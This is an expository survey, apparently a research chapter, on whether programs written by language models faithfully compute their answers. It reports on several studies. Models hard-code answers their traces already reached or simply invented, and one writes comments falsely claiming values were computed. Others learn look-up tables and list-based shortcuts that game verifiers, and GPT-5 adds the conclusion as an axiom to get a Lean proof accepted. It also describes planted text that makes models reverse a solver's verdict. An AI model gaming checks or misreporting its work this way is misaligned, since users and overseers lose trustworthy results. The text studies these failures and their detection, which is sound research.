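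In one calendar problem, Emily, Melissa and Frank need to meet for half an hour, and Frank doesn't want to meet after 9:30. In its trace, GPT-OSS went through the three schedules and found that only 9:00 to 9:30 worked. It then wrote a program that tried each starting minute in turn until it found the same slot.

This was typical. Solver-like behavior appeared in 85% of the traces, and 77% included a complete answer. The solver-like behavior took up 24% of all the reasoning tokens, even though most of the prompts asked for a program that "solves it directly rather than solving it yourself in prose".

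The amount grew with problem size in two of the datasets. On Meeting Planning, it rose from an average of 3,873 tokens for the smallest third of problems to 10,971 for the largest third. On the same problems, solver-like text took up 20 percentage points more of the trace when the program had to be in Python than when it had to be in Z3. In Z3 the solver finds the order in which to visit friends, but in Python the model has to program that search, and the model often seems to have worked through the order in prose instead.

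Amonkar, Kayan and colleagues (2025), in *A Reality Check of Language Models as Formalizers on Constraint Satisfaction Problems*, had noticed the same behavior in two older models. They sorted 160 traces by hand, and fewer than half of those from DeepSeek-R1 were mainly about code. They suspect this is because developers train reasoning models to reach solutions. Direct answers were also more accurate than answers from programs in 12 of 16 pairings of a reasoning model with a dataset.

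The extra work seems to have little effect on the program's accuracy. When the 2026 study compared attempts at the same problem, a ten-percentage-point increase in the share of solver-like text changed accuracy by less than one point. Programs that followed a trace with no solving were somewhat less accurate, mostly because more of them crashed.

### Three people and three chairs

Solving the problem in the trace is wasteful, but it affects the explanation only if the program uses some of that work. Amonkar and colleagues sort programs by how much they use, and illustrate this with a small seating problem. Ann, Bob and Cy sit in chairs 1 to 3, Ann sits somewhere to the left of Bob, and Cy doesn't sit in chair 1. Two seatings are possible: Ann, Bob, Cy and Ann, Cy, Bob.

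A program that solves this could look as follows (the programs here are invented):

```
from itertools import permutations
for ann, bob, cy in permutations([1, 2, 3]):
    if ann < bob and cy != 1:
        print(ann, bob, cy)
        break
```

It tries the six seatings in order and prints `1 2 3`, the chairs of Ann, Bob and Cy in that order. But suppose the trace already contains the answer Ann, Cy, Bob, written `1 3 2`. The table shows four programs the model might write next. The last column shows what would happen if the trace's answer were instead Cy, Ann, Bob, which is wrong because it breaks the rule about Cy.

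| Label | What the program does | Output | With the mistaken trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard-coded | runs `print(1, 3, 2)` | `1 3 2` | prints the forbidden seating |
| Partly fixed | puts Cy in chair 2 and searches for the other two | `1 3 2` | puts Cy in chair 1 and finds no seating |
| Steered | tries all six seatings, but the trace's seating first | `1 3 2` | moves on to a permitted seating |
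| Independent | tries all six in the usual order | `1 2 3` | prints `1 2 3` as before |

The first three programs copy all or part of the answer. The steered program is the mildest case because it still checks the trace's seating against both rules. The independent program happens to print the other permitted seating, so a program can disagree with the trace even when both are right.

A decision counts as inherited only if the model had to solve part of the problem to make it. If a question rules out Tuesday, a program that skips Tuesday hasn't inherited that decision, because the question already states it. Some inheritance is hard to avoid. For example, a BlocksWorld question may contain a numerical rule that PDDL can't express, such as one about blocks whose numbers are multiples of 3. The model then has to work out in the trace which blocks the rule covers.

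### How often programs inherit an answer

Of the 2,000 attempts, 1,791 produced a program that ran and printed something. Of these, 163 (9%) inherited at least part of the answer. The table also shows how many programs were correct when the trace reached a wrong answer.

| Label | Programs | Correct despite a wrong answer in the trace |
|---|---|---|
| Hard-coded | 47 | 0 of 19 |
| Partly fixed | 88 | 1 of 13 |
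| Steered | 28 | 2 of 2 |
| Independent | 1,628 | 27 of 84 (32%) |

The counts for wrong traces are small, but they fit the seating example. A program that computes its own answer may still be right when the trace's answer is wrong, which is impossible for a program that hard-codes the trace's answer.

When the trace's answer was right, programs of every kind were correct at least 93% of the time, and all 26 hard-coded programs were correct. So a developer who checks only outputs can't tell copying from computing. Inheriting programs were also no less accurate on average, since the traces were usually right. But users may believe a solver has checked the answer when none has.

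One of the hard-coded programs answers a question about meeting a friend, Robert. In the trace, the model calculates that the traveller should wait until 10:58, walk for 17 minutes and meet Robert from 11:15 to 1:15. The program lists four sentences that already contain these times, then prints them. It doesn't include Robert's available hours or the minimum length of the meeting, so a reader can't tell from the program whether the plan meets those constraints.

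GPT-OSS wrote all 47 hard-coded programs, all in Python and 40 of them for Meeting Planning, while DeepSeek and Qwen wrote none. GPT-OSS wrote no hard-coded programs for those problems in Z3, though 14 of its Z3 programs were partly fixed. The overall rate is therefore a poor guide to any particular model. Half of GPT-OSS's Python programs for Meeting Planning inherited something, but the figure was below 10% for most other combinations of model, task and language.

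### The same wrong answer twice

Oddly, 37 of the 84 independent programs whose traces had reached a wrong answer printed that same answer (last row of the table). These programs apparently searched for a solution themselves and made the same mistake.

A shared misreading would explain this. If the model misreads 9:18 as 9:16, it will use 9:16 both when it solves the problem in prose and when it writes the constraint, so even a program that really searches for the answer will reproduce the error. The earlier study by Amonkar and colleagues found such errors, including this example. In a hand-checked sample, 95% of the semantic errors in Qwen3's programs were misstated constraints.

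Gemma may also have missed some inheritance, which can be subtle, as in the trace about Emily, Melissa and Frank. At first, the trace left open whether Frank's preference limited the start of the meeting or the end. After finding the 9:00 slot and stating that it was the only solution, GPT-OSS required the meeting to end by 9:30 "to be safe". Gemma labelled the program independent, which is correct by the definition, and both readings give the same slot. But GPT-OSS chose the constraint after it had found the answer, and in a harder problem such a choice could rule out the correct answer.

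Amonkar and colleagues don't determine the cause. In one check, a human agreed with Gemma on all ten independent programs, but those weren't chosen for having repeated an error. To find the cause, someone would have to compare the constraints in the 37 programs with the questions.

For a user, this makes agreement between the trace and the program weaker evidence than it would be if the two were really separate, but it is still some evidence. Independent programs matched the trace's answer in 1,027 cases, and only 37 of those matches were on an answer known to be wrong. When a program is hard-coded, agreement is almost guaranteed, so it gives no evidence that the answer is right.

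### Warnings and batches

The simplest remedy is to tell the model not to write programs that copy their answers. Amonkar and colleagues tried two warnings, each with a worked example about someone's wages. The first warned against working out the answer and then writing code that prints it. The second warned against doing any arithmetic with the given numbers before writing the code.

Without a warning, solver-like text took up 20% of the average trace. Either warning cut this by about a quarter without changing accuracy, but DeepSeek and Qwen still did some solving in nearly every trace.

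The warnings worked much better against outright copying. GPT-OSS's hard-coded programs on Meeting Planning fell from 40 to none with the first warning and to one with the second. But partly fixed programs, which compute the times but visit the friends in an order the model chose in the trace, went from 11 to 15 with the first warning and to 7 with the second. A developer who searched only for printed answers would miss these programs and think the first warning had solved the problem.

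Giving the models five problems at once cut solver-like tokens per problem by 62%, but it cut the rest of their reasoning by about as much. Accuracy fell by about 6 points overall and by 15 to 26 points on the logic puzzles.

### Hiding the values until the program runs

Withholding the numbers was the remedy that worked. A calendar question normally gives names, a day and clock times. The altered version replaces these with placeholders. For example, Person1 and Person2 need a meeting of length D1 on Day1, between T3 and T5. Person1 is free all day, and Person2 is busy from T3 to T2 and from T4 to T6. The numbering is shuffled, so T2 isn't necessarily earlier than T3.

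The model writes its program using these placeholders. The program receives a table of their values only when it runs, for instance T3 = 9:00 and D1 = 30 minutes. It then looks up the values, searches for a slot and prints real times.

Amonkar and colleagues tested this with GPT-OSS and Qwen on Calendar Scheduling and Meeting Planning. Solver-like tokens fell by 97%, from 2,820 to 78 per problem. On the same problems, the two warnings had cut them by 32% and 18%. The true reduction may be larger, because Gemma overcounted solver-like text in these traces. Accuracy rose by 2.6 points, which could be due to chance.

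The largest gain was for GPT-OSS on Meeting Planning in Python, the combination with the 40 hard-coded programs, where accuracy rose from 66% to 82%. Of the 28 problems that it newly got right, 13 had previously had a program that inherited its answer. (It must also have lost 12 that it used to get right, so some of the change is just variation between attempts.)

Placeholders work because they restrict the encoder. The designs in the earlier sections restrict what the reader receives, but their encoders see the whole input and can work out the answer before they produce anything. Here the language model never sees the values. Write $S$ for the structure of the question, $V$ for the values and $P$ for the program. The model writes $P$ from $S$ alone, so

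$$I(P; V \mid S) = 0,$$

which means that once the structure is known, the program carries no information about the values. If the output depends on them, it does so because the interpreter looked them up and the code did something with them. The values do go around the model and straight to the interpreter, which looks like a bypass. But an interpreter can use them only in the way the program spells out, so anyone can read how they affect the answer.

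A model can still write a program that guesses the answer. In the calendar question, the program could always start the meeting at T2, when Person2's first engagement ends, without checking that there is enough time before T4. That program would often be right. The structure also reveals some information about the values, such as that the working day and Person2's first engagement start at the same time, because T3 stands for both. A model can also misread the structure and write a program that computes the wrong thing from the right values.

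The method also needs questions that a model can't answer without knowing the values. The question about Janet's eggs would suit it well, because a model can write the formula without knowing that there are 16 eggs. The seating problem wouldn't, because changing Ann, Bob and Cy to Person1, Person2 and Person3 leaves the rules the same, and the model can solve the puzzle as before. This is presumably why Amonkar and colleagues didn't try placeholders on ZebraLogic or BlocksWorld. Questions that depend on general knowledge are even less suitable, since a model can't recall the density of a pear without being told that the question is about a pear.

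Their questions also came from benchmarks with a regular format. In ordinary text, someone or something has to find the values before they can be hidden. Hiding them made Qwen's traces 54% longer. In the longest traces the researchers read, the extra text was about making the program handle hidden values, such as a meeting that ends at midnight.

### Answers that nobody worked out

Adikari and Herath (2026) found a much higher rate in *An Empirical Evaluation of Cost-Efficient Large Language Models on Algorithmic Programming Tasks*. They asked three small models (Gemini Flash 3, GPT-5.4 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5) to write Java methods that solve 992 problems from Project Euler, a collection of mathematical problems that each have a single numerical answer. The prompt told the models not to put in known answers directly, but 2,913 of the 7,593 methods (38.4%) contained no attempt to compute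 the answer.

That figure leaves out 246 methods that contain a real calculation but return a fixed number. With these included, about 41.6% of the methods return something they didn't compute.

The models mostly made these answers up rather than copying them. When Adikari and Herath compared 1,843 fixed values with published solutions, only 92 matched. Nearly all the matches were for older problems, whose solutions people have discussed online for years. For problems from 401 onwards, 0.1% of the values were right. In the formalization study, by contrast, GPT-OSS had worked out the answers it hard-coded, and more than half were correct.

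Some of GPT-5.4 mini's methods avoided solving the problem in a way that is hard to detect. In one set-up, 792 methods called a function that multiplied the problem's number by 97, added 13 and scrambled the result, without using the problem itself. Each method returned a different, plausible-looking answer, and all 792 were wrong. A search for fixed numbers in the code wouldn't find these methods, because they do compute something. Elsewhere, 18 methods had a comment that falsely described a value as computed by the code.

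The test conditions encouraged fake answers. The models were told in the prompt to keep their first draft without checking it, and they had no way to report that they couldn't solve a problem. Many of the problems are very hard, and even the methods that contained a real attempt were right only 19.3% of the time. In half the set-ups, the models also had to put a hundred solutions into one file. Asking for a separate file per problem reduced the number of fake answers in every case.

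The rate ranged from 4.7% to 87.0% across the eight set-ups, each run only once. The 38.4% figure therefore mostly reflects what small models do when they have to fill in a form they can't complete, and is a poor guide to what a strong model does with one question and time to think. The study does show that models can hard-code answers even when told not to. Checking the code's structure was useless for detecting this here, since every method had exactly the required signature.

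### Shortcuts learned in training

Training can teach a model to copy answers. In *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (May 2026), training led Gemma3-4B to write look-up tables. In one example, the model had to repair a program that checks whether a small pattern occurs in a grid. The prompt included eight tests with their expected results and an instruction not to hard-code them. The trained model wrote code that compared the input with each of the eight test grids and returned the matching "Yes" or "No".

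By the end of training, the programs passed nearly all the visible tests but only about 32% of the hidden ones. A larger version of the model with 12 billion parameters showed the same pattern.

These answers came from the prompt, so the model didn't need to work them out in its trace, and anyone checking the trace for them would usually have found nothing. The researchers also tried changing the training, for example by having only the reasoning text directly drive updates to the model. The models still wrote the table after these changes, but it usually appeared in the trace as well.

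Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, found a similar shortcut in much stronger models. Their task describes several trains, labels each as eastbound or westbound, and asks for a logical rule that explains the labels, such as "a train is eastbound if it carries a red car". Some models instead wrote a list: train 0 is eastbound, train 1 is eastbound, and so on. A checker accepts such a program if it only tests whether each train gets the right label.

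To catch this shortcut, Helff and colleagues rename the trains and cars and run the same program again. A rule about red cars still works after the renaming, but a list of names fails. GPT-5-mini took the shortcut more often at higher reasoning effort, with 0 cases at the lowest setting, 32 at medium and 84 at high. Across all the models, 40 shortcuts were on the easier half of the difficulty levels and 458 on the harder half. In some programs, the list looked like a rule, but its conditions named particular cars.

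The models that used this shortcut had been trained by reinforcement learning with automatic checks. The GPT-4 models and Ministral, which hadn't, never used it. Those models differ in many other ways, so Helff and colleagues also trained two copies of one model. The copy rewarded by the simple checker increasingly relied on the shortcut, while the copy whose checker renamed the objects hardly used it. This is good evidence that the simple checker caused the behaviour, though it comes from only one kind of puzzle.

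Placeholders hide the details before the model writes its program, so the model can't use them. Renaming changes the details after the program is written, which exposes a program that depended on them.

### Checking that a program uses its input

In *Once Upon an Input*, Stein, Velingker and colleagues (2025) tried to screen out programs that don't compute their answers, as the model writes them. They first tested Program of Thoughts with Gemini 2.0 Flash on a range of benchmarks. Even on tasks that suit a program, more than half the programs hard-coded the answer.

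In one example, the model had to count the large objects in a picture that were in front of a cyan object and behind a brown ball. It reasoned in the program's comments, set one variable to 2 and another to 1, and had Python add them to get 3. The correct answer was 1. Python did the addition, but the model had already done the counting, which was the actual task, in the comments.

Their own method, PIPS, has the model first turn the question into structured data, such as a list of the objects with their colours, sizes and positions. The model then writes a function that takes this data as input. Another language model call and an interpreter check the program against eight criteria, including whether it uses the input to compute the answer. If the program fails, the model tries again. On tasks that suit a program, this reduced the number of hard-coded answers by up to 75.6%.

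Replacing hard-coded answers with real computations raised accuracy by only 5.2 percentage points across 1,138 cases, compared with 20 points for programs whose syntax errors PIPS had fixed. The effect depended heavily on the model. On a task about matching brackets, PIPS raised the share of programs that computed their answers from below 10% to about 90% for all three models. Accuracy rose from 17.5% to 50.6% for GPT-4.1-mini, but fell from 63.7% to 60.6% for o4-mini, a reasoning model that could evidently do the task without code, and from 8.1% to 5.0% for Gemini.

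Requiring a program can also make answers worse when the question doesn't suit one, such as whether a remark is sarcastic. On these tasks, Gemini did best when it reasoned in prose and worst when PIPS made it write real code. The full method therefore has the model first decide whether to write a program. When that choice affected the answer, Gemini chose correctly 65% of the time.

The check on the input also covers only the step from structured data to answer. The model still reads the whole question when it writes the structured data, so it could choose an answer first and then list objects and positions that lead to it, much as it could choose a density for the pear. The function would still use its input properly and pass the check. Stein and colleagues acknowledge that this first step is not guaranteed to be faithful.

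## Can a program run correctly and still misstate the problem?

A program can compute its answer from its input, with nothing copied from a reasoning trace, and still answer a different question from the one in the text. The interpreter can't detect this, because it receives only the program. Researchers ran into the problem years before PAL, in *semantic parsing*, the task of turning a sentence into a small program that runs on a table or database.

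### Right by accident

Writing the correct program for every training sentence takes a lot of work, so researchers often trained semantic parsers on questions and answers alone. The parser searches for programs that return the known answer, and training then makes it more likely to produce those programs. Some of these programs are *spurious*, meaning they return the right answer but don't reflect what the question means.

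Pasupat and Liang (2016), in *Inferring Logical Forms From Denotations*, give the example of a table of race results and the question of where the last first-place finish occurred. (One column is left out here.)

| Year | Venue | Position | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | Hungary | 2nd | 47.12 |
| 2003 | Finland | 1st | 46.69 |
| 2005 | Germany | 11th | 46.62 |
| 2007 | Thailand | 1st | 182.05 |
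| 2008 | China | 7th | 180.32 |

The answer is Thailand. A correct program finds the first-place rows and returns the venue of the last one in the table. Another finds the same rows but returns the venue of the one with the longest time, which is also Thailand. A third takes the year in the table's last row, subtracts 1, and looks up the venue for 2007. All three compute the answer from the table, so they would all pass a check for hard-coded answers.

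On average, about 25,000 programs per question returned the right answer. For the questions that Pasupat and Liang had annotated, an average of about 3,000 programs were correct, so most of the 25,000 were probably spurious.

Changing the table exposes many of the spurious programs. In one altered table, Germany has a first place with a time of 180.32 and China has a later first place with a time of 47.12. The right answer is now China, but the program that looks for the longest time returns Germany. Pasupat and Liang generated 30 altered tables per question, picked the five that would best separate the programs, and paid workers to answer the question on each. The workers' answers ruled out 92.1% of the spurious programs, excluding the 11.3% of questions where they ruled out every program and the 9% where they ruled out the correct ones.

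A program that misstates the question can still return the right answer by coincidence. *Neural Symbolic Machines* (2016) mentions a program that looks up a person's place of birth when the question asks for the place of death, which works for anyone who died where they were born. Such coincidences are common when there are few possible answers. With yes-or-no questions, a program unrelated to the question is right about half the time. *Weakly-supervised Semantic Parsing with Abstract Examples* (2017) used a dataset that pairs each sentence with four different pictures. If the answers are balanced and independent, an unrelated program gets all four right only one time in sixteen.

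Training can entrench a spurious program once the parser has found it. *From Language to Programs* (Guu, Pasupat and colleagues, 2017) uses instructions such as one to move a man in a yellow hat to the left of a woman in blue. A program that moves whoever wears a red shirt to position 1 can produce the same final scene. On average, at least 1,600 programs per example produced the right result, but almost none of them matched the instruction's meaning.

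In reinforcement learning, the training update for one example is

$$\nabla G = \sum_z p(z \mid x)\, R(z)\, \nabla \log p(z \mid x),$$

where $p(z \mid x)$ is the probability that the parser writes program $z$ for input $x$, and $R(z)$ is 1 if the program gives the right result and 0 otherwise. Each successful program gets a push in proportion to the probability it already has. If a spurious program starts out 100 times as likely as the correct one, it gets about 99% of the push. Short programs tend to start ahead. With ten equally likely choices for each symbol, a program with two extra symbols is 100 times less likely.

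Guu and colleagues added randomness to the search and weighted successful programs more equally during training, which improved accuracy considerably. But the reward is still the same for a correct program and a spurious one that gives the same result. The checker in the previous section that accepted a list of eastbound trains in place of a rule had the same weakness.

### Proofs from the wrong premises

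A language model can also translate a problem into Lean, a language for mathematical proofs with a checker that verifies every step. An *axiom* in Lean is a statement that the checker accepts without proof, and a *theorem* is a statement that needs one. Suppose a problem says that all swans are white and that Sam is a swan, and asks whether Sam is white. Leaving out the lines that declare the names, a faithful translation with its proof is:

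```
axiom P1 : ∀ x, Swan x → White x
axiom P2 : Swan sam
theorem goal : White sam := P1 sam P2
```

The symbol `∀ x` means "for every x", and the last line proves the theorem by applying the rule about swans to Sam. But a model could also write this:

```
axiom P3 : White sam
theorem goal : White sam := P3
```

Lean accepts both. The second proof is valid, but it assumes what it was supposed to prove.

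In ordinary mathematics an extra axiom is easy to detect, because nearly all proofs use the same few. *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP\* = RE* (2026) describes a large complexity theory proof whose Lean code was written entirely by AI agents. An automatic audit confirmed that the main theorem depends only on Lean's three standard axioms, but people still had to check the theorem's statement, and every definition it uses, against the original paper. Such an audit helps little with a word problem, because the model writes every premise as an axiom and an invented one looks like the rest.

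A small mistake in translating a statement can make it trivially true. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) uses the example "Every continuous function on a compact set attains its maximum." (A closed interval, such as the numbers from 0 to 1, is compact.) A faithful translation requires a single point $x$ at which the function is at least as large as at every other point $y$. A translation that reverses the order of the quantifiers requires only that for every $y$ there is some $x$ at which the function is at least as large as at $y$. This is always true, since $x$ can be $y$ itself, so proving it establishes nothing about maxima.

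Another version is false because it omits the condition that the set isn't empty, and an empty set has no point at which to attain anything. The English sentence omits the condition too, so the most literal translation is unfaithful here. According to *The Faithfulness Gap*, current translation systems accept all three versions.

### GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 on 303 logic problems

Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut (2026) tested whether models exploit this freedom in *Do LLMs Game Formalization?*. They define *formalization gaming* as a translation error that allows a proof a faithful translation would have ruled out. The definition depends only on the outcome, not on intent.

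The experiment tested GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1, both from 2025, on 203 problems from the FOLIO collection and 100 from Multi-LogiEval. Each problem has premises and a conclusion in English. The model had to translate them into Lean and then prove the conclusion, prove its negation, or answer "uncertain". If Lean rejected the code, the model could revise it, up to three attempts in all. Each condition ran three times.

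In the single-pass condition, the model wrote the axioms, the theorem and the proof together, and its definite answers were right 94% to 98% of the time. To put pressure on the model, Kim and colleagues then told it to prove a conclusion true and, in a separate run, to prove it false, with permission to report failure. Another version added a hint that a literal translation might not be enough and left out the worked example of reporting failure. The models still mostly reported failure when told to prove the wrong conclusion, and Kim and colleagues found no systematic gaming.

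The hint may have had some effect. Another model, Claude Opus 4.5, judged the translations behind 124 wrong answers. It rated 17 of the 49 translations made with the hint as unfaithful, compared with 12 of the 75 made without it.

The other 95 are puzzling, because a valid proof from faithfully translated premises shouldn't lead to a wrong answer. Either the problem is faulty or ambiguous, or the judge missed an error. Both happened in this study. Eight FOLIO problems had contradictory premises or a wrong label, and when Kim and colleagues checked 50 of the judge's cases by hand, they found six errors it had missed. In one problem, DeepSeek-R1 translated a design *by* Max as a design that Max *adores*. This reading was explicit in its reasoning trace, but the judge did not flag it. The finding of no systematic gaming is therefore only as reliable as the judge, which is known to miss errors.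 This is a particular concern for proofs that reached the right answer, because Kim and colleagues only sampled those.

### Splitting the work in two

In the two-stage condition, the model first wrote the axioms and the theorem, with a placeholder for the proof. In a second call, it received this code and the English text, and had to replace the placeholder with a proof without changing the axioms or the theorem. One might expect this to prevent gaming, since the model finishes the translation before it starts the proof.

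GPT-5 added axioms anyway in 107 of 909 runs, and DeepSeek-R1 did so once. Kim and colleagues excluded two of GPT-5's cases because the problems themselves were faulty, and the judge classified the other 105.

| What GPT-5 added | Cases |
|---|---|
| The conclusion itself | 59 |
| Common knowledge that the premises don't state | 17 |
| An invented fact | 13 |
| A contradiction, from which anything follows | 12 |
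| A mistranslated premise | 2 |
| Nothing unfaithful | 2 |

GPT-5 seems to add axioms as a fallback after a proof fails. It added them on 88 problems, and on 73 of those it did so in some runs but not in others. On these 73 problems, runs with an added axiom took 2.06 attempts on average, compared with 1.31 for runs without one.

The design of the experiment probably encouraged this. The first stage produced a theorem that might not be provable, and the second stage had to return complete code and couldn't send the theorem back. If the conclusion was false or undecidable, no honest proof existed. The model could still answer "uncertain", and at least once GPT-5 did so after adding the conclusion as an axiom. The 107 cases therefore measure how often GPT-5 broke an instruction, not how often it misled anyone about the answer.

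Separating the stages didn't make the answers more reliable either. With separate stages, GPT-5 gave a definite answer to "uncertain" FOLIO problems 90 times over the three runs, compared with 13 in the single-pass condition. DeepSeek-R1's count rose from 12 to 55.

### The medals in Tokyo

The two models differed in how they handled a gap in the premises of FOLIO's problem 177. One premise is that the United States won the most medals in Tokyo. The conclusion, marked "true" in the answer key, is that it won the most medals in the last summer Olympic games. A strict proof needs the unstated rule that if an event took place somewhere, whoever won the most medals in that place won the most at the event.

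| | GPT-5 | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Premise in Lean | the US won the most medals in a place, Tokyo | the US won the most medals at the last Olympics |
| Conclusion in Lean | the US won the most medals at the last Olympics | the same statement as the premise |
| Change in the second stage | adds the conclusion as an axiom | none |
| Answer | uncertain | true |

GPT-5 treated the place and the event as separate, so it couldn't derive the conclusion. It could have added the missing rule, but it added the conclusion itself. DeepSeek-R1 translated the premise as if it were already about the Olympics. Its reasoning trace includes the remark that this reading would "make the theorem trivial", but the translation used it anyway.

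A simple program can find GPT-5's extra line by checking whether the list of axioms from the first stage matches the list from the second. DeepSeek-R1's two lists are identical because its error was already in the first, so this check misses it. Finding that error requires comparing the meaning of the axioms with that of the English premises, and the judge got this comparison wrong here.

Most people would, like DeepSeek-R1, take "in Tokyo" to mean the Games, but the proof doesn't show that the model made this assumption. If the premise had been about a swimming championship in Tokyo, the same shortcut would have produced an unsupported conclusion, and Lean would still have accepted the proof. Kim and colleagues report that DeepSeek-R1's errors arose in the first stage, but they don't count how many made a proof easier. This case therefore shows that the behaviour occurs, but not how common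 it is.

### Inability or convenience

Many mistranslations are plain mistakes. Lyu and colleagues describe a problem about a man who loses 1.25 pounds a week on one breakfast and gains 1.75 on another. The diets differ by 3 pounds a week, but their model's program didn't give the two numbers opposite signs, which only made its answer wrong. The model had misunderstood the question in 12 of the 100 GSM8K errors they examined. Kim and colleagues found a sentence about "someone" that a model translated as "at least one person" in one run and as "everyone" in another. Such variation can block a proof as easily as allow one, so it suggests inability more than gaming.

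A mistranslation is *convenient* if it gets the program past a check. The axioms GPT-5 added fit this description well, since they tended to follow failed attempts and most were the very statement it had to prove.

Convenient errors can arise without any intent to cheat. *LeanSide* (2026) describes a system that translates students' proofs into Lean step by step. Experts found that it had translated 18 of 1,038 correct steps and 22 of 117 incorrect steps unfaithfully. In 12 cases, a student had made a small slip, such as forgetting to transpose a matrix, so that the dimensions no longer matched. Lean rejected the faithful translation, and the system revised it until Lean accepted it, correcting the student's mistake in the process. The prompt had instructed the model to preserve the student's meaning even when it was wrong.

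The retry loop acts somewhat like Guu and colleagues' reward. It keeps any program that passes and discards the rest, so it may never keep a program that faithfully translates a mistake.

*FaithformBench* (2026) calls this *silent correction*, in which an invalid step is given a true translation. In *error induction*, a valid step is given a false one. If someone already knows whether the original step was valid, Lean can help find both errors, because a prover can try to prove the translation or its negation. That doesn't work for *semantic drift*, in which the translation has a different meaning but the same truth value as the original. The reversed statement about maxima is an example, since the original theorem and the trivial version are both true.

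### Comments that don't match the code

A program can also translate the problem correctly but have misleading comments. People who don't read code depend on the comments, and Lyu and colleagues suggest that these users could find errors by reading them. But their main experiments did not require the code to match the comments.

They did test some constraints separately, using the dependencies that the comments list in arithmetic problems. If the comment on step 5 is "depends on 4", the first two rules require the code below it to use the result of step 4 and no other earlier result. The third rule forbids loops in the declared dependencies. Between 1.0% and 8.9% of the generated programs broke at least one rule. Enforcing all three lowered accuracy on every dataset, by up to 5.9 percentage points.

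These figures probably understate the mismatch, because the rules cover only which results a step uses, not what it does with them. In 24 of the 100 GSM8K errors that Lyu and colleagues analyzed, the comment stated the right sub-question but the code failed to answer it, so a user who read only the comments would have found nothing wrong. Some of that code used undefined variables, so these errors again look like inability.

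The comments influence the code more on some tasks than on others. When Lyu and colleagues removed all comments from the examples in the prompt, accuracy on GSM8K hardly changed (71.6% with comments, 72.0% without), but accuracy on the questions about family relationships fell from 58.9% to 8.3%. So the comments in the arithmetic programs did little to help the model find the answer, even though they look like the reasoning behind it.

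*Talking to Itself While Coding* (2026) tested the influence of comments more directly by giving models comments written by a stronger model. Comments describing a correct solution raised the share of programs that passed their tests by 17.2% on average. Comments about a different problem lowered it by 20.8%, and comments describing a wrong solution to the right problem left it unchanged. The programs that passed with wrong-solution comments can't have followed them, so a model can write correct code under a description of an incorrect method.

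In *Decodable but Not Faithful*, Ananthula and Kumarappan (2026) report a more extreme mismatch. They trained small models to read a piece of code, explain it in prose, and then fill in labelled fields about it. One field was the code's time complexity, or how its running time grows with input size. Given selection sort, which takes about four times as long when a list doubles in length, a model filled in this field correctly. But its prose described a program that adds up a list in a single pass, and gave that program's complexity. Only about 18% of the explanations they reviewed stated the right time complexity, compared with the 33% expected from guessing among three options.

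This is weak evidence about current models, because the study used versions of GPT-2 with 124 million parameters and training data that deliberately paired code with explanations of other code. That pairing may also be why the result was below chance. The more general finding comes from a possible remedy that Ananthula and Kumarappan tested. They added a training loss that made the correct labels readable from the network's internal activity while it processed the explanation. A simple classifier could then recover the labels almost perfectly, but the explanations stayed wrong, even when the loss was weighted 10,000 times as heavily. The loss shaped the internal activity but didn't train the model to write different words. So an auditor who found the right complexity inside the network could not conclude that the explanation stated it.

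### From the solver's verdict to the user's answer

In many systems a language model also reports the result. *Analyzing the Narration Gap in LLM-Solver Loops* (Huang and Deng, 2026) divides such a system into three steps: a model turns the question into a formula, a solver decides the formula, and a model tells the user what the solver found. Some solvers also produce a *certificate*, a record that a separate program can check to confirm the verdict on the formula, but this check does not cover what the model tells the user.

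Errors can occur in the last step because a solver's verdict often needs interpreting. To check that a system never enters an unsafe state, a developer may ask the solver to find a case in which it does. The verdict "unsatisfiable" then means no such case exists and the system is safe. A model can repeat this verdict correctly and still report that the system is unsafe.

Huang and Deng tested five open models on this step, planting misleading text in the material the models read. The planted text could make a model reverse a conclusion that the solver had correctly established, sometimes even while the model repeated the solver's verdict accurately. Warning the models about untrusted text reduced the problem but did not eliminate it. Since these failures occurred under attack, they don't show how often a model misreports a solver's result in normal use.

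Huang and Deng also prove which checks would catch a reversed conclusion. Let $v$ be the solver's verdict and $\rho(v)$ the answer it implies, so that $\rho(\text{unsatisfiable})$ is "safe". If a check only tests whether the model repeated $v$ correctly, it misses every case in which the model then draws the opposite conclusion. Comparing the conclusion with the verdict the model *reported* misses the cases in which it got both wrong. Only comparing the conclusion with $\rho(v)$ catches every reversal. But a system that can compute $\rho(v)$ can print it directly without using the model's conclusion, which is what they recommend. The printed answer is correct only if the formula translated the question faithfully, so this wouldn't have helped with the medals in Tokyo.

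## What happens when a program calls a neural network?

Python can divide muffins among children, but it has no built-in way to find them in a photograph. Surís, Menon and Vondrick (2023), in *ViperGPT*, therefore gave a language model a list of functions that run existing vision networks, and had it write programs that call them. One of their questions is how many muffins each child in a picture can have for it to be fair. In simplified form, the program is:

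```
muffins = image.find("muffin")
kids = image.find("kid")
answer = len(muffins) // len(kids)
```

The function `find` runs an object detector. The detector found eight muffins and two children, and Python divided 8 by 2 to get 4. VisProg, from Gupta and Kembhavi's *Visual Programming* (2022), works in much the same way.

Surís and colleagues write that their approach "guarantees faithfulness by construction". The survey *Thinking with Images for Multimodal Reasoning* (2025) likewise describes the program as the explanation. This is partly right. The language model that writes the program receives the question but not the picture, so it can't copy an answer from the picture, just as the scheduling programs with placeholders couldn't copy times. A person can also check the 8 and the 2 against the photograph.

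The program doesn't show how the detector recognised a muffin, though, and most mistakes seem to occur inside the vision networks. *Enhancing Visual Programming for Visual Reasoning via Probabilistic Graphs* (2025) reports a manual check of 100 VisProg examples from each of three datasets, in which most errors came from the vision networks and very few from the programs. In one case, the program correctly split a question about a plastic laptop or chair into one question per object, but the network incorrectly answered that the laptop wasn't plastic.

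### A one-line program

ViperGPT's functions include `simple_query`, which sends a picture and a question to BLIP-2, a network that answers questions about pictures. Surís and colleagues meant it for questions that don't break down any further, such as what animal a picture shows. But the language model could also write this:

```
answer = image.simple_query("How many muffins can each kid have for it to be fair?")
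```

Suppose BLIP-2 returns 4. The interpreter has run the program exactly as written, but the program shows only that BLIP-2 gave this answer. BLIP-2 may have counted and divided, or it may have produced a likely number without counting. With the three-line program, a user who spots two more muffins can change the 8 to 10 and get 5, but here the user can correct only the answer itself.

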